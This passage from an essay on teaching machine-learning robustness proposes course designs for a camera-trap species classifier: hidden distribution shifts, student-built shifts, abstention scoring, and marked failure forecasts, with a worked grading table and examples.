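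Developers launched these protocols for their own reasons, which partly answers the objection about closed worlds. Kirtac and Maple still chose the categories after the events, and others can prepare for those protocols now that the data are public. But a team could freeze a model today and test it on whatever appears in the next six months. A course with access to live camera traps could do the same with next season's photos if someone has time to label them.

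### Assignments that hold something back

The simplest way to bring open-ended novelty into a course is to hide the kind of shift until students have submitted their models. Berkeley's project did this, but its students prepared for their own list of familiar shifts. They might have learned more if the project had also required them to diagnose what changed once the teacher revealed the shift.

Students can also build shifts for each other, much as SAIL-ON's game developers did for the other teams. Annotators for the language dataset ANLI similarly wrote sentences to fool a strong model. Building a shift makes students consider which assumptions a model depends on. Their shifts may not be very original, though, and if a teacher rewards them for lowering accuracy, many will just cover parts of the images with black rectangles.

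Marks for abstention would remove the Berkeley students' reason for ignoring unfamiliar objects. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points, and abstaining earns nothing. If the student's model is right with probability p, answering is worthwhile when

p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c / (1 + c)

With c = 3, the model should answer only when its confidence is above 75%. The teacher should also ask why the model abstained, since abstaining on every dark photo does not necessarily show understanding.

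The most direct way for students to practice thinking beyond a list is to write a forecast, before the test, of how their model will fail, why, and what observation would prove them wrong. The Berkeley group that worried about open refrigerators had part of such a forecast and could have tested its explanation with a few photos of closed refrigerators.

Of these designs, only Berkeley's hidden perturbations appear to have a documented trial in a course on robustness, and that trial had no comparison group. SAIL-ON and ANLI show that withheld and adversarial tests are workable for research teams and paid annotators, but they provide no evidence about what students learn.

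### An illustration with marks

In a hypothetical assignment, teams train a species classifier on photos from ten cameras, and each team also prepares 100 photos with a shift of its own choice. The teams hand in their frozen models and forecasts before seeing anyone else's photos. The teacher then tests each model on two sets, one from another team and one of ordinary photos from the training cameras, without saying which is which. The ordinary set is included to prevent teams from raising their scores through constant false alarms, which was possible in SAIL-ON.

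| Part | Marks | What earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 30 | Three possible failures, each with a cause, a test and a probability |
| Score on the two hidden sets | 20 | 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining, −3 for a wrong one |
| Shift for another team | 20 | A clear change, with labels that two outsiders agree on; nothing for the damage done |
| Diagnosis | 30 | What changed, the evidence for it, and which data or remedy would help |

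Suppose that on the shifted set, team A gets 60 photos right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 30. It scores 60 − 30 = 30 points. Team B uses the same classifier but also answers those 30 photos, getting 20 right and 10 wrong. With 80 right and 20 wrong in total, it scores 80 − 60 = 20 points. Team B has higher accuracy, but team A scores more because the classifier was right on only two thirds of the uncertain photos, below the 75% needed to make answering worthwhile.

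Each forecast is worth 10 marks, with 6 for the cause and the test. One might read: "Nearly all our bobcats stand in dry grass, so the error will be at least 15 points higher for bobcats on tarmac. Probability 70%." The other 4 marks depend on the probability p that the student gave:

4 × [1 − (p − o)²]

Here o is 1 if the forecast comes true and 0 if it doesn't. This student gets 3.6 marks if it comes true and 2.0 if it doesn't, while someone who always writes 50% gets 3 either way. Students maximize their expected mark by giving their honest probability. They could still make safe forecasts that would be true of any classifier, so the marker should give the 6 marks only for a cause specific to the student's own model.

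The team tests its forecast during the diagnosis, whatever the hidden shift turns out to be. A good forecast about tarmac therefore earns marks even if the hidden shift is a camera mounted too low. Adding 15 kinds of noise to the training photos could help with at most 20 of the 100 marks.

A bolder version lets teams keep the same photos and change the question. A team might ask which animals look sick. A species classifier should then abstain on the whole set, and its builders have to notice this themselves, because the images are the same. After a year or two, students will have heard about this trick, and the teacher will need another one.
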